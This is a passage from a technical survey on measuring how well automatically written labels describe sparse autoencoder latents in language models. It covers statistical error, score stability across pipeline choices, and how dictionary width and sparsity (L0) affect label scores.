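Halving the error takes four times as many texts, which a rare latent may not have. With 20 texts the standard error is about 0.10, and the formula becomes unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars of this kind are usually much too narrow for small tests, and advise against using them with fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case, a scorer that gets all 20 texts right has a standard error of zero, although its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 0.86. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives that avoid this problem,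 including Bayesian intervals.

The formula also assumes that the texts are independent, but passages from the same document are not. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that correcting for this dependence tripled the standard error. The simplest remedy is to take only one test text from each document.

### Same texts, repeated answers and the bootstrap

The reuse gap compares two labels on the same texts, so it is affected only by texts where the scorer is right with one label and wrong with the other. The table shows the resulting error for 200 texts when neither label is truly better.

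| Texts on which exactly one label gives the right answer | Standard error of the gap | Gap that chance can produce |
|---|---|---|
| No pairing, separate texts for each label | 0.043 | 0.085 |
| 60 of 200 | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| 20 of 200 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| 6 of 200 | 0.012 | 0.024 |

Pairing helps most when the two labels mean nearly the same thing. The experimenter also needs the most precision in those cases, because the true gap is likely to be small.

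Some of the remaining error comes from the scorer, which may give different answers to the same text. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of items. Their variances add up to the total variance, and averaging repeated answers reduces only the prediction noise. For a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 percentage points to be distinguishable. Either pairing the models' results by question or averaging repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

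Repeats bring diminishing returns. Miller calculates that if texts range evenly from those the scorer always gets wrong to those it always gets right, asking about each text twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. Under that assumption, no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. In detection, it makes sense to reshuffle the groups of five texts each time, in case the order affects the answers. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, using detection to compute all four scores of a re-scoring test five times for 300 latents, with 200 texts per score, would cost about 70 dollars.

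If the scorer's probabilities are available, we can use the probability it gives the right answer instead of sampling repeatedly. Miller warns against lowering the scorer's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. At temperature zero, a text that the scorer would otherwise get right 60% of the time counts as always right, and one at 40% counts as always wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the part of the variance that repeated sampling can't remove.

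A simple average needs no bootstrap, but the bootstrap works well for a test over many latents, where texts are grouped by latent. The experimenter draws whole latents at random with replacement, since all the texts of one latent share the same two labels, then recomputes the average gap. This is repeated a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases.

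An average over many latents is much more certain than a judgment about any single label. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.10 across 300 latents, their average has a standard error of 0.006. But among 1,000 latents whose old labels are as good as the fresh ones, about 25 would appear to need a new label at the usual 95% level.

*A Calibrated Instrument* also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to measure how much they differ when nothing has changed. A re-scoring test can include the same check by comparing two fresh labels for one target latent, each written from different example texts. If old and fresh labels differ no more than two fresh ones do, the test gives no evidence that the change of dictionary matters. The paper also fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference. Without such a limit (0.03, for example), old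 labels could seem fine only because a test with few texts is too imprecise to detect a gap.

### What happens when the pipeline changes

Standard errors don't cover the other arbitrary choices in a pipeline, such as which examples the explainer sees. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied four of these choices one at a time:

- the corpus: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or code from GitHub
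- the draw: five random selections of 10 texts from the 100 on which the latent fired most strongly, with a new label for each
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original label and three paraphrases of it, all tested on the same texts

The experiments used one BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents for the small model Pythia-160M and one with 65,536 latents for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. Both SAEs had an L0 of 160. Gemini Flash did all the scoring, and each condition covered 100 to 267 latents. The four scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity here depends on the label, unlike in the intruder test. The scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the label's concept, and the purity score measures whether the latent fires more strongly on the texts that express it clearly.

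To measure stability, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If latents differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.10, and one latent's score varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.0100 / (0.0100 + 0.0025) = 0.80. An ICC of 0.5 means that noise and real differences are equally large. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values from 0.75 good. The estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores for one latent vary as much as scores for different latents.

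| What varied | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
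| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Detection scores are stable when the explainer or the wording changes, but no type of score is stable when the corpus or the sample changes. Low agreement between corpora isn't always noise, because a latent can behave differently in code and in encyclopedia articles. But van der Ben and colleagues report poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

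The small number of texts must explain part of the instability between draws. With 10 active and 10 silent texts, a detection score can change only in steps of 0.05. Within each draw, scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across latents, so there was little real difference between latents for the ICC to detect. Scores should be more stable with 200 texts per latent, but nobody has repeated the study at that size.

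The average simulation scores also suggest a problem other than random noise:

| Draw | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Each average covers well over 100 latents and should vary by only about 0.02 or 0.03 by chance. The two models have no latents in common, yet their averages rise and fall together, and purity follows nearly the same pattern. Something about each draw, perhaps the order of the selected texts, seems to have shifted the scores of all latents at once. The published simulation prompt also specifies one number per text instead of one per token, which leaves few numbers to correlate.

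Such shifts affect the choice of formula. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation* that the one-way ICC, used here for draws, counts a shift shared by all subjects as noise within each subject. They call this version "invalid and misleading" in that situation and recommend reporting two others, one of which ignores shared shifts. The values for simulation and purity may therefore be too pessimistic. A shift that affects both labels equally would cancel out in a reuse gap.

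### Rankings that do not repeat

A shared shift can't change which latents rank highest, but the rankings were unstable too. Van der Ben and colleagues listed the 10 highest-scoring latents from each draw. To compare two lists, they divided the number of latents the lists shared by the number of distinct latents across the two. They then divided the result by its value for random lists, so a "lift" of 1 means the two lists overlap no more than random ones do.

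| Lift between draws, top 10 | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.82 | 2.09 | 6.19 | 1.68 |
| Apertus | 0.97 | 0.99 | 4.52 | 2.22 |

Two random lists of 10 from 239 latents would share 0.4 latents on average. Detection's lift of 2.09 therefore means less than one shared latent, and fuzzing's 6.19 means two or three. Detection scores move in coarse steps, so many latents must have tied, which makes the top 10 by detection partly arbitrary. Still, someone who re-scores only the ten best labels from one run would be testing a nearly random selection.

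Average detection scores for Pythia, however, stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across all five draws. A stable average for a dictionary is therefore not evidence that any one label's score is stable.

### Similar labels with different scores

The old and fresh labels need scoring even when their wording agrees, although skipping it would save compute. For latent 2208 of the Pythia SAE, all five draws produced almost the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, with an average cosine similarity of 0.964 between the labels' embeddings. Their simulation scores still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while detection stayed at 0.65. The spread in simulation scores must come mainly from the texts or the scorer's answers.

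Similarity figures are also hard to interpret because even unrelated labels score highly. One Apertus latent received labels about titles and headings, passive constructions, or assembly code, depending on the corpus, yet the average similarity between these labels was 0.81. Across all Pythia latents, average similarity was 0.84 between corpora, 0.85 between explainers, 0.89 between draws and 0.94 between paraphrases. A similarity of 0.85 between an old and a fresh label would therefore be weak evidence that they mean the same thing.

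### A stability check and a reporting checklist

van der Ben and colleagues propose a check to run before anyone interprets a difference in scores. The experimenter repeats the evaluation several times and changes only one factor, by default the draw. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift of the top-ranked latents is at least 2. Passing shows only that the scores are repeatable, since a label can be consistently wrong.

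They also list what every paper should report:

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and subject matter |
| Sampling | Number of active texts and how they were selected |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a warning if there was only one |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | The ICC, the lift or both |

For a re-scoring test, the list should also include the scorer, its prompt, and the number and kind of texts that don't activate the feature. The test should also apply the stability check to the reuse gap itself, because the difference between two labels' scores on the same texts can be fairly stable even when the scores are not.

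The study's main finding is that pipeline choices cause more variance than SAE architecture. In its variance table, architecture accounts for at most 2% on Pythia and at most 3% on Apertus, except in detection on Apertus, where it reaches 15% (11% in the paper's text). These shares add up to about 100% over the five factors, so they leave out the differences between latents. The study also didn't match latents across SAEs. It shows that average scores are similar across architectures, but many individual labels could still fail when the dictionary changes.

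Van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer and one layer per model, and they don't claim that their results hold for other scorers or layers. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases that it later scored, which may have made wording seem less important than it is. In a small follow-up with paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini, detection and simulation scores stayed stable, with ICCs of 0.87 and 0.80.

### Is fuzzing unreliable?

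van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every kind of variation, although Paulo and colleagues found it the closest of their scores to human ratings. The two groups used the same name for quite different tests.

| | Paulo and colleagues | van der Ben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gemma 2 9B | Pythia-160M, Apertus-8B |
| Examples shown to the explainer | 40 | Up to 10 |
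| Active test texts per latent | 100, from the whole activation range | 10, from the strongest |
| Scorer | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini Flash |
| Typical fuzzing score | Median 0.76 | Means from 0.51 to 0.57 |

A random label has a median fuzzing score of 0.51 in Paulo and colleagues' tests, so the fuzzing test in the newer study barely distinguished right labels from wrong ones. Detection scores were also lower in the newer study, but by less, averaging 0.60 to 0.70. The placement of the wrong marks may explain part of the difference. Van der Ben and colleagues describe fuzzing as a test within active texts, and EleutherAI's scorer had failed almost completely on wrongly marked active texts.

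A score near chance often has a low ICC, because the ICC depends on how much the latents differ as well as on the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.80 when latents differ by 0.10 but only 0.26 when they differ by 0.03. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* describes the same effect in medicine. The ICC fell as the health states involved more cognitive impairment because the ratings became more alike, not because the raters became less consistent.

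A score can average near chance and still have a high ICC. Some labels could score 0.40 every time and others 0.64, giving an average of 0.52 and an excellent ICC. When the draw changed, fuzzing had the highest ICC and the highest lift of the four scores, despite averages close to chance. "Unreliable across all conditions" is therefore too strong as a comparison with the other scores.

The criticism is more convincing for paraphrases. On Pythia, fuzzing scores varied across latents nearly as much as detection scores did (standard deviations of about 0.09 and 0.11), so a lack of spread can't explain fuzzing's much lower ICC. These figures imply that a new wording typically moved a fuzzing score by about 0.08 and a detection score by about 0.05. Scores change in steps of 0.05, so that is one or two changed answers. If this noise came only from using few texts, using ten times as many would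 raise fuzzing's ICC from 0.24 to about 0.76. More texts would help less if the scorer really reacts to the wording.

Paulo and colleagues did not report repeated runs, but their human ratings give an indirect estimate of reliability. If errors are independent, a score can't correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability. The correlation of 0.69 with those ratings therefore implies a reliability of at least 0.48, though with only 81 labels this minimum is uncertain. Their version of fuzzing is probably reliable enough to use alongside detection. The experimenter should use 200 texts, put the wrong marks in texts where the feature is inactive, and first check that real labels score clearly higher than shuffled ones.

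### How much the scorer, explainer and corpus matter

Paulo and colleagues also changed one part of their pipeline at a time. The table gives median detection scores for the SAE with 131,000 latents. The usual setup, which uses Llama 3.1 70B as explainer and scorer, 40 examples, and RedPajama-v2 texts, scores 0.74.

| Changed part | Alternative | Median detection |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.72 |
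| Scorer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 |
| Explainer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 |
| Explainer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 |
| Explainer | A person (100 latents) | 0.74 |
| Corpus | The Pile | 0.76 |
| Examples shown | 10 | 0.71 |
| Choice of examples | Strongest activations only | 0.72 |

Capable explainers are almost interchangeable on average, and none of these changes moves the median by more than 0.04. For fuzzing, using the 8B model as either explainer or scorer lowers the score by 0.06. These shifts are small compared with the random error in one label's score, but testing more latents doesn't reduce them. If Llama 8B scored the old labels and Llama 70B scored the fresh ones, an average reuse gap of 0.04 could appear even if the dictionary hadn't changed.

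Changing the corpus had little effect on the median here, but in van der Ben and colleagues' study it had a large effect on individual latents. These results are compatible because individual scores can rise and fall without moving the median. On Pythia, average detection scores stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four corpora, although the ICC was only 0.15. The corpus also determines which latents can be tested. Of the 258 Pythia latents that fired in the sample from the Pile, 190 fired in all four corpora.

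### What a re-scoring test can hold fixed

| Source of noise | Can the test hold it fixed? | Remedy for what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus and test texts | Yes, for two labels on one latent | Repeat with a second corpus |
| Scorer and prompt | Yes, if the model's weights are public | Score old and fresh labels in the same run |
| The scorer's answers | No | Average repeats or use probabilities |
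| Examples behind the fresh label | No | Write several fresh labels and average their scores |
| Examples behind the old label | No, they are in the past | Write more labels for the source latent |
| Explainer | Only if the old one is still available | Subtract the new pipeline's gain on the source latent |

The old label came from a single draw, so it may be unusually good or bad. This doesn't matter to a user deciding whether to keep or discard that particular label. But to learn whether labels from this pipeline generally remain accurate on a different dictionary, the experimenter should generate several labels for each source latent and test them all on the target.

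Pairing also works only partly when comparing the old label's scores on its source latent and the target latent, because the two latents fire on different texts and the tests can share only some of them. With 200 texts per test, the scores can differ by as much as 0.085 by chance even if the label fits both latents equally well. A drop from 0.80 to 0.74 for one label is therefore weak evidence that its meaning has changed, but the same average drop over several hundred latents would be hard to attribute to the choice of texts.

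## What dictionary width does to scores and labels

Labels for wider dictionaries score higher on average than labels for narrower ones. The studies that found this wrote new labels at each width, so they did not test whether labels written for a narrower dictionary still fit a wider one.

### How much scores rise

Paulo and colleagues scored labels for dictionaries of two widths on Gemma 2 9B. For comparison, they also labelled the model's neurons, counting only the 32 most active on each token. The table gives median scores, with the interquartile range in brackets.

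| What the labels describe | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| 16,000 latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Neurons | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |

If each median is computed from about 500 latents, chance could produce a difference of roughly 0.02, so the rise with width is probably real, but it is small. Assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions, a random label from the wider dictionary would have a higher detection score than one from the narrower dictionary only about 57% of the time. Replacing the explainer with Llama 3.1 8B changed the median detection score by as much.

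Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *SAEBench*, a benchmark with eight measures of SAE quality. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven architectures on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

To measure interpretability, they picked 1,000 latents per SAE that were not dead (permanently silent) and recorded activations on 2 million tokens of the Pile, in sequences of 128 tokens. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from each latent's strongest sequences and from others drawn with probability proportional to activation. It then judged 14 shuffled sequences for each label:

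- 10 random sequences
- the 2 sequences with the strongest activations
- 2 sequences drawn in proportion to activation

The score is the share of correct answers. If the latent did not activate on the random sequences, a judge that always answered no would get 10 of 14 right, or 71%, so these scores can't be compared with balanced accuracy. The test also includes few weak activations, so using a label that covers only the strong ones lowers the score only slightly.

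Average scores generally rose with width for all seven architectures. They also rose consistently as Gemma Scope's dictionaries grew from 16,000 to 1 million latents, on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The main comparison averages over SAEs with L0 between 40 and 200. A separate breakdown by L0 compares 16,000 with 65,000 latents, because the effect of width on the benchmark's measures varies with sparsity.

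Higher scores for fresh labels can even be a disadvantage for someone reusing old ones. Suppose an old label scores 0.70 on both its source latent and its target latent. If a fresh label for the target scores 0.74, the reuse gap is 0.04 even though the old label's score did not drop.

### L0 also differs in the Gemma comparison

The two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries differ in L0 as well as width. Paulo and colleagues list the L0 of every layer's SAE, and the wider dictionary has a higher L0 at some layers and a lower one at others.

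| Layer | L0 with 16,000 latents | L0 with 131,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 33 |
| 14 | 35 | 56 |
| 20 | 36 | 34 |
| 32 | 34 | 51 |

The wider SAE has a higher L0 than the narrower one in 20 of the 42 layers and a lower L0 in the other 22. L0 averages 39 across the narrower SAEs and 43 across the wider ones. Sparsity could therefore explain part of the difference in scores, and the direction of its effect could depend on which layers supplied the latents. A cleaner test of width would use only layers 16 to 23, where the two L0 values differ by at most 4.

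SAEBench has less of this problem. Its TopK SAEs have L0 values fixed in advance, so the range from 40 to 200 contains the same three settings (40, 80 and 160) at every width. For SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, the L0 values may still differ somewhat between widths. Scores rose with width for both kinds of SAE, so width itself probably raises them.

### Better scores, narrower coverage

A wider dictionary tends to have narrower latents, which are easier to describe. Dorrell recalls an early example involving base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A small SAE had one latent for base64 text, while a larger one had separate latents for its digits, its letters and the parts that encode ASCII characters. Each of the three can have an accurate label, and all three labels could score higher than the original. But someone who wants to detect base64 text now needs all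 three latents, and the old label is too broad for each of them.

Dorrell's analysis of the training objective implies that this refinement continues as the dictionary widens and that, in the limit, every direction that occurs in the data gets its own latent. Karvonen and colleagues similarly point out that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly and still explain nothing useful. But Peng and colleagues found that some general latents returned in very large dictionaries, so refinement isn't always one-way in practice.

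Another SAEBench measure gives indirect evidence that concepts spread over more latents in wider dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned gender along with profession. They then removed the 20 latents most strongly associated with gender and measured how well the classifier could recognize professions in a balanced set. For most architectures, removing the latents worked less well in wider dictionaries, though Matryoshka SAEs generally improved with width. The decline mostly persisted when the number removed ranged from 5 to 500, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause.

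The test itself may also cause part of the rise in scores. Paulo and colleagues warn that random negatives become less informative as latents become more specific. Suppose a topic appears in 2% of texts. In a narrow dictionary, one latent covers the whole topic. In a wide dictionary, ten latents each cover a tenth of it, and the explainer labels all ten with the topic's name. Nine out of ten texts that fit each label now don't activate its latent. The label's balanced accuracy against random negatives is still 0.991, because only 1.8% of the texts that don't activate the latent are about the topic. Hard negatives are therefore even more necessary for comparing widths than for testing within one dictionary.

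### Feature sensitivity

A latent's coverage can also have gaps that its active texts don't reveal. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a latent fires on texts similar to those that activate it. They measure it without a label:

1. Run the model over 2 million tokens and collect 15 short texts that activate the latent. Ten have the strongest activations, and five are drawn in proportion to activation.
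2. Show these texts to GPT-4.1-mini, with the active tokens marked, and ask for new texts that share their consistent traits.
3. Run 10 of the new texts through the model and the SAE, and count the share that activates the latent.

One latent, for example, fires on the word "resource" in programming questions and code. Its examples include a question about the Java equivalent of a JavaScript resource folder. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a new question about configuring a resource directory in a Python application.

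Tian and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4.1-mini an automatically written label along with the examples. The new texts then activated the latent less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

The test covered 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with 1 million. The average latent therefore missed about 14% of similar texts in the largest dictionaries, roughly double the 7% missed in those with 65,000 latents. Even a perfect label for an average latent in the largest dictionaries would wrongly predict activity on about one in seven such texts.

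An insensitive latent can still have a high-scoring label. In one dictionary with 1 million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had an interpretability score of at least 0.9 under SAEBench's method. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. The usual scores don't detect this because their active texts are all ones on which the latent fired, and their random negatives rarely include texts that fit the label.

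To check whether GPT-4.1-mini's texts really resembled a latent's examples, human annotators compared texts with the examples without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. The annotators saw only latents with high interpretability scores, so the check is weaker evidence about latents with vague patterns.

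Tian and colleagues still found the decline with width after reweighting the latents so that every dictionary had the same mix of common and rare ones. They also report it for all seven SAEBench architectures, including Matryoshka. The effect may be slight in those smaller dictionaries, though. Their filtering summary for Gemma-2-2B lists an average sensitivity of 0.984 at 4,000 latents and between 0.978 and 0.986 at 65,000, depending on the architecture.

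Tian and colleagues shortened each example to the active token and 10 tokens on either side, then kept only latents that still fired on at least 90% of the shortened examples. This filter matters for the larger dictionaries too.

| Latents in dictionary | Share excluded by the filter |
|---|---|
| 65,000 | 51.0% |
| 131,000 | 59.4% |
| 262,000 | 66.6% |
| 524,000 | 73.2% |
| 1 million | 78.8% |

The results for the widest dictionaries therefore describe only about a fifth of the latents considered, and probably the simpler ones. Other cut-offs gave the same trend, but the true decline could be larger than measured. The excluded latents also pose a problem for detection, because if a latent depends on distant context, a scorer given only a short text may lack the information to judge the label.

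Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity, but the test works whatever the cause. Tian and colleagues did not try it across two dictionaries, but an experimenter could do so by writing new texts from the source latent's examples and counting how many activate the target latent.

### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Narrow dictionaries have a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that if an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated concepts separately, it mixes part of one into the latent for the other. They call this feature hedging.

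Their toy example has two concepts with perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, both of length 1, and an SAE with a single latent. The general concept, $f_1$, is present on 25% of tokens. The specific one, $f_2$, occurs only with $f_1$, on a fifth of those tokens. The activation vector is therefore $f_1$ on 20% of tokens, $f_1 + f_2$ on 5%, and zero on the rest.

To see why mixing helps, let the latent use the same direction, $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$, for encoding and decoding, and ignore biases and the sparsity penalty. The average squared reconstruction error is

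$$0.30 - 0.25\cos^2\theta - 0.10\sin\theta\cos\theta - 0.05\sin^2\theta$$

A latent that represents only $f_1$ has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.050. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when $\tan\theta \approx 0.24$. Training therefore favours a latent with about a quarter as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$, and the SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained learned this ratio. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this mixing, because $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$ and adding it doesn't make the latent fire more often.

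Hedging can mislead the explainer. In this example, the latent's activation is 0.97 when only the general concept is present and 1.20 when the specific concept is present too. If the explainer is given only the strongest activations, all its examples will contain the specific concept, although four fifths of the active tokens do not, and the label will probably be too narrow.

Moving that label to a wider dictionary could make it much less accurate. Chanin and colleagues find that when a second latent is available, absorption replaces hedging, and the general latent stops firing where the specific one fires. The old label would then describe exactly the tokens on which the general latent no longer fires. A search by decoder direction would still choose the general latent, because its cosine similarity with the old one is 0.97, compared with 0.85 for the specific latent. This is a worst case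 derived from the toy model, and nobody has measured how often it happens to real labels.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| More severe in | Narrower dictionaries | Wider dictionaries |
| Caused by | The reconstruction loss | The pressure for sparsity |
| Requires | Any correlation between concepts | One concept that implies another |
| Affects | Encoder and decoder alike | Encoder and decoder differently |

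If the concepts are correlated but each can occur alone, a strong enough penalty can remove the mixing. If they tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of the second concept, and the penalty does not help. In both cases, an SAE with two latents learned the two concepts correctly.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training it. They trained a copy without the additions on the same tokens. If hedging had mixed the new latents' concepts into the old ones, the old directions should now shift along the new ones. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between old latent $i$'s decoder directions in the two versions. The hedging degree is

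$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert \text{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{new}})\rVert - \lVert \text{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{rand}})\rVert\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of old latents. The first term is the size of the part of $\delta_i$ that lies in the space spanned by the 64 new directions. The second is the same quantity for 64 random directions, which corrects for shifts due to chance.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree was far higher in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536. Hedging is therefore probably a smaller concern for labels from Gemma Scope, whose narrowest dictionaries for this model have about 16,000 latents. It matters more for the inner blocks of Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the activations on their own and so behave like very narrow dictionaries.

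Adding even one latent to an SAE can change an existing one. When Chanin and colleagues added a latent to an SAE that had 8,192, the new latent fired on references to CSS, the language for styling web pages. Among the old latents, one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link CSS files, lost the most of the new latent's direction. Its label may well still fit, but the experiment didn't include labels.

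### Rare latents that never get a score

Wider dictionaries also have more latents that fire too rarely to test. In Paulo and colleagues' sample of 10 million tokens, about 39,000 latents in the wider dictionary (30%) fired at most 200 times, compared with about 1,600 (10%) in the narrower one.

In their intervention experiments, they excluded latents that fired on fewer than 200 tokens. Their usual method needs 40 texts that activate a latent to write its label and another 100 to test it. A latent with 200 activations may not have 140 separate texts, because several activations often fall in the same passage. Tian and colleagues required 15 examples in 2 million tokens, equivalent to 75 in 10 million.

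The missing latents could change the ranking of the two widths. Suppose that the published detection medians, 0.74 and 0.70, are averages over the testable 70% of the wider dictionary and 90% of the narrower one. If the untested latents would average $m$ in both, the averages for the whole dictionaries are

$$0.7 \times 0.74 + 0.3m \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 0.70 + 0.1m$$

These are equal at $m = 0.56$. If labels for rare latents scored below that, the narrower dictionary would have the higher average.

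The evidence on rare latents is mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that don't recur across seeds are rarer and have labels with lower detection scores. But when Paulo and colleagues switched to the Pile, the share of latents with fewer than 200 activations fell from 30% to 15%, and the median detection score rose slightly. Many of the latents that seemed rare may have responded to kinds of text that the first corpus lacked.

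Running more text gives rare latents more examples, but slowly. A latent that fires on one token in a million needs at least 140 million tokens to supply 140 examples. For latents that do get a score, the experimenter can reweight as Tian and colleagues did, grouping latents by how often they fire and giving more weight to groups that are scarcer in a given dictionary than in the average one. Reweighting can't make up for a group with no tested latents, so the experimenter should report the share of untested latents next to the average score.

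In a re-scoring test, the missing latents are likely to be the ones whose old labels fit worst. Take two source latents that each fire 1,000 times in the sample. One keeps a single counterpart in the wider dictionary, which also fires about 1,000 times and is easy to test. The other splits into ten latents that fire 100 times each, too few for the usual recipe. If the experimenter drops those ten, the average includes the first label but not the second, which is now too broad for each of its counterparts. Testing the second label on the ten latents as a group would keep it in the sample, but the experimenter needs a larger corpus to measure how badly it fits each one.

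## What L0 does to scores and labels

Two dictionaries of equal width can still differ in L0. A latent in the sparser dictionary fires on fewer texts than its counterpart in the denser one, mostly because it no longer fires on texts where the counterpart is only weakly active. This can change a label's score even if the latent still represents the same concept. The latent's direction can also change, because an SAE limited to a few latents per token reconstructs better if each latent contains parts of several concepts. A label can keep a high score after such a change, even though it no longer describes everything the latent adds to the reconstruction.

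### Weak activations disappear at low L0

Under JumpReLU, and under BatchTopK after training, a latent fires when its encoder output exceeds a threshold. Higher thresholds lower L0 by removing each latent's weakest activations. Under TopK, a latent fires on a token only if its output is among the $k$ largest for that token. Suppose a latent has an output of 4 on two tokens, but ranks 20th among all latents on the first and 50th on the second. It fires on both tokens with $k = 128$, but only on the first with $k = 32$.

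Losing weak activations matters because labels predict them poorly. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, measured this for SAEs and for transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation. They divided each latent's activations into ten bands by strength, gave the explainer four texts from each band, and tested the label on five other texts from each. Accuracy fell as activations got weaker, and faster for SAEs than for transcoders. The explainer saw examples from every band, so the fall can't be due only to labels written from the strongest texts. Accuracy probably falls further for labels that are written only from the strongest texts, since Paulo and colleagues found that these often fail to cover the rest of the range.

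In an invented example of how L0 affects a score, the scorer uses a certain label and accepts 50% of the texts in the weakest tenth of a latent's activations, 55% in the next tenth, and so on up to 95% in the strongest. It also rejects 95% of random texts on which the latent is silent. A sparser dictionary has a latent with the same direction, but without the weakest three tenths of the activations.

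| | All ten tenths | Strongest seven tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Active texts accepted | 72.5% | 80% |
| Score with random negatives | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Score with the dropped texts as negatives | – | 0.625 |

The score with random negatives rises by almost 0.04, although neither the label nor the concept has changed. The dropped texts now count as silent, but the scorer still accepts 55% of them because they fit the label fairly well. If the experimenter uses the dropped texts as hard negatives, the score drops to 0.625. The same change in L0 can therefore make a label look better or worse, depending on the negatives.

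### How average scores change with L0

Most studies find that fresh labels score better in sparser dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with target L0 values from 20 to 640 and report that lower L0 often improves interpretability. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied SAEBench's method to 90 SAEs of their own. These had about 16,000 latents each and covered three language models, five architectures and six L0 values from about 50 to 820. Interpretability was again highest at the lower L0 values and declined gradually as L0 rose.

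*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) provides indirect support. The benchmark measures how differently latents respond to pairs of stories with opposite content, without using a language model as a judge. It agreed with SAEBench about which of two SAEs was more interpretable in 70.1% of comparisons. Subtracting a penalty for L0 raised the agreement to 77.3%, so an SAE's L0 helps to predict its SAEBench ranking. The trend in CE-Bench's final score is weaker evidence because that score includes the penalty.

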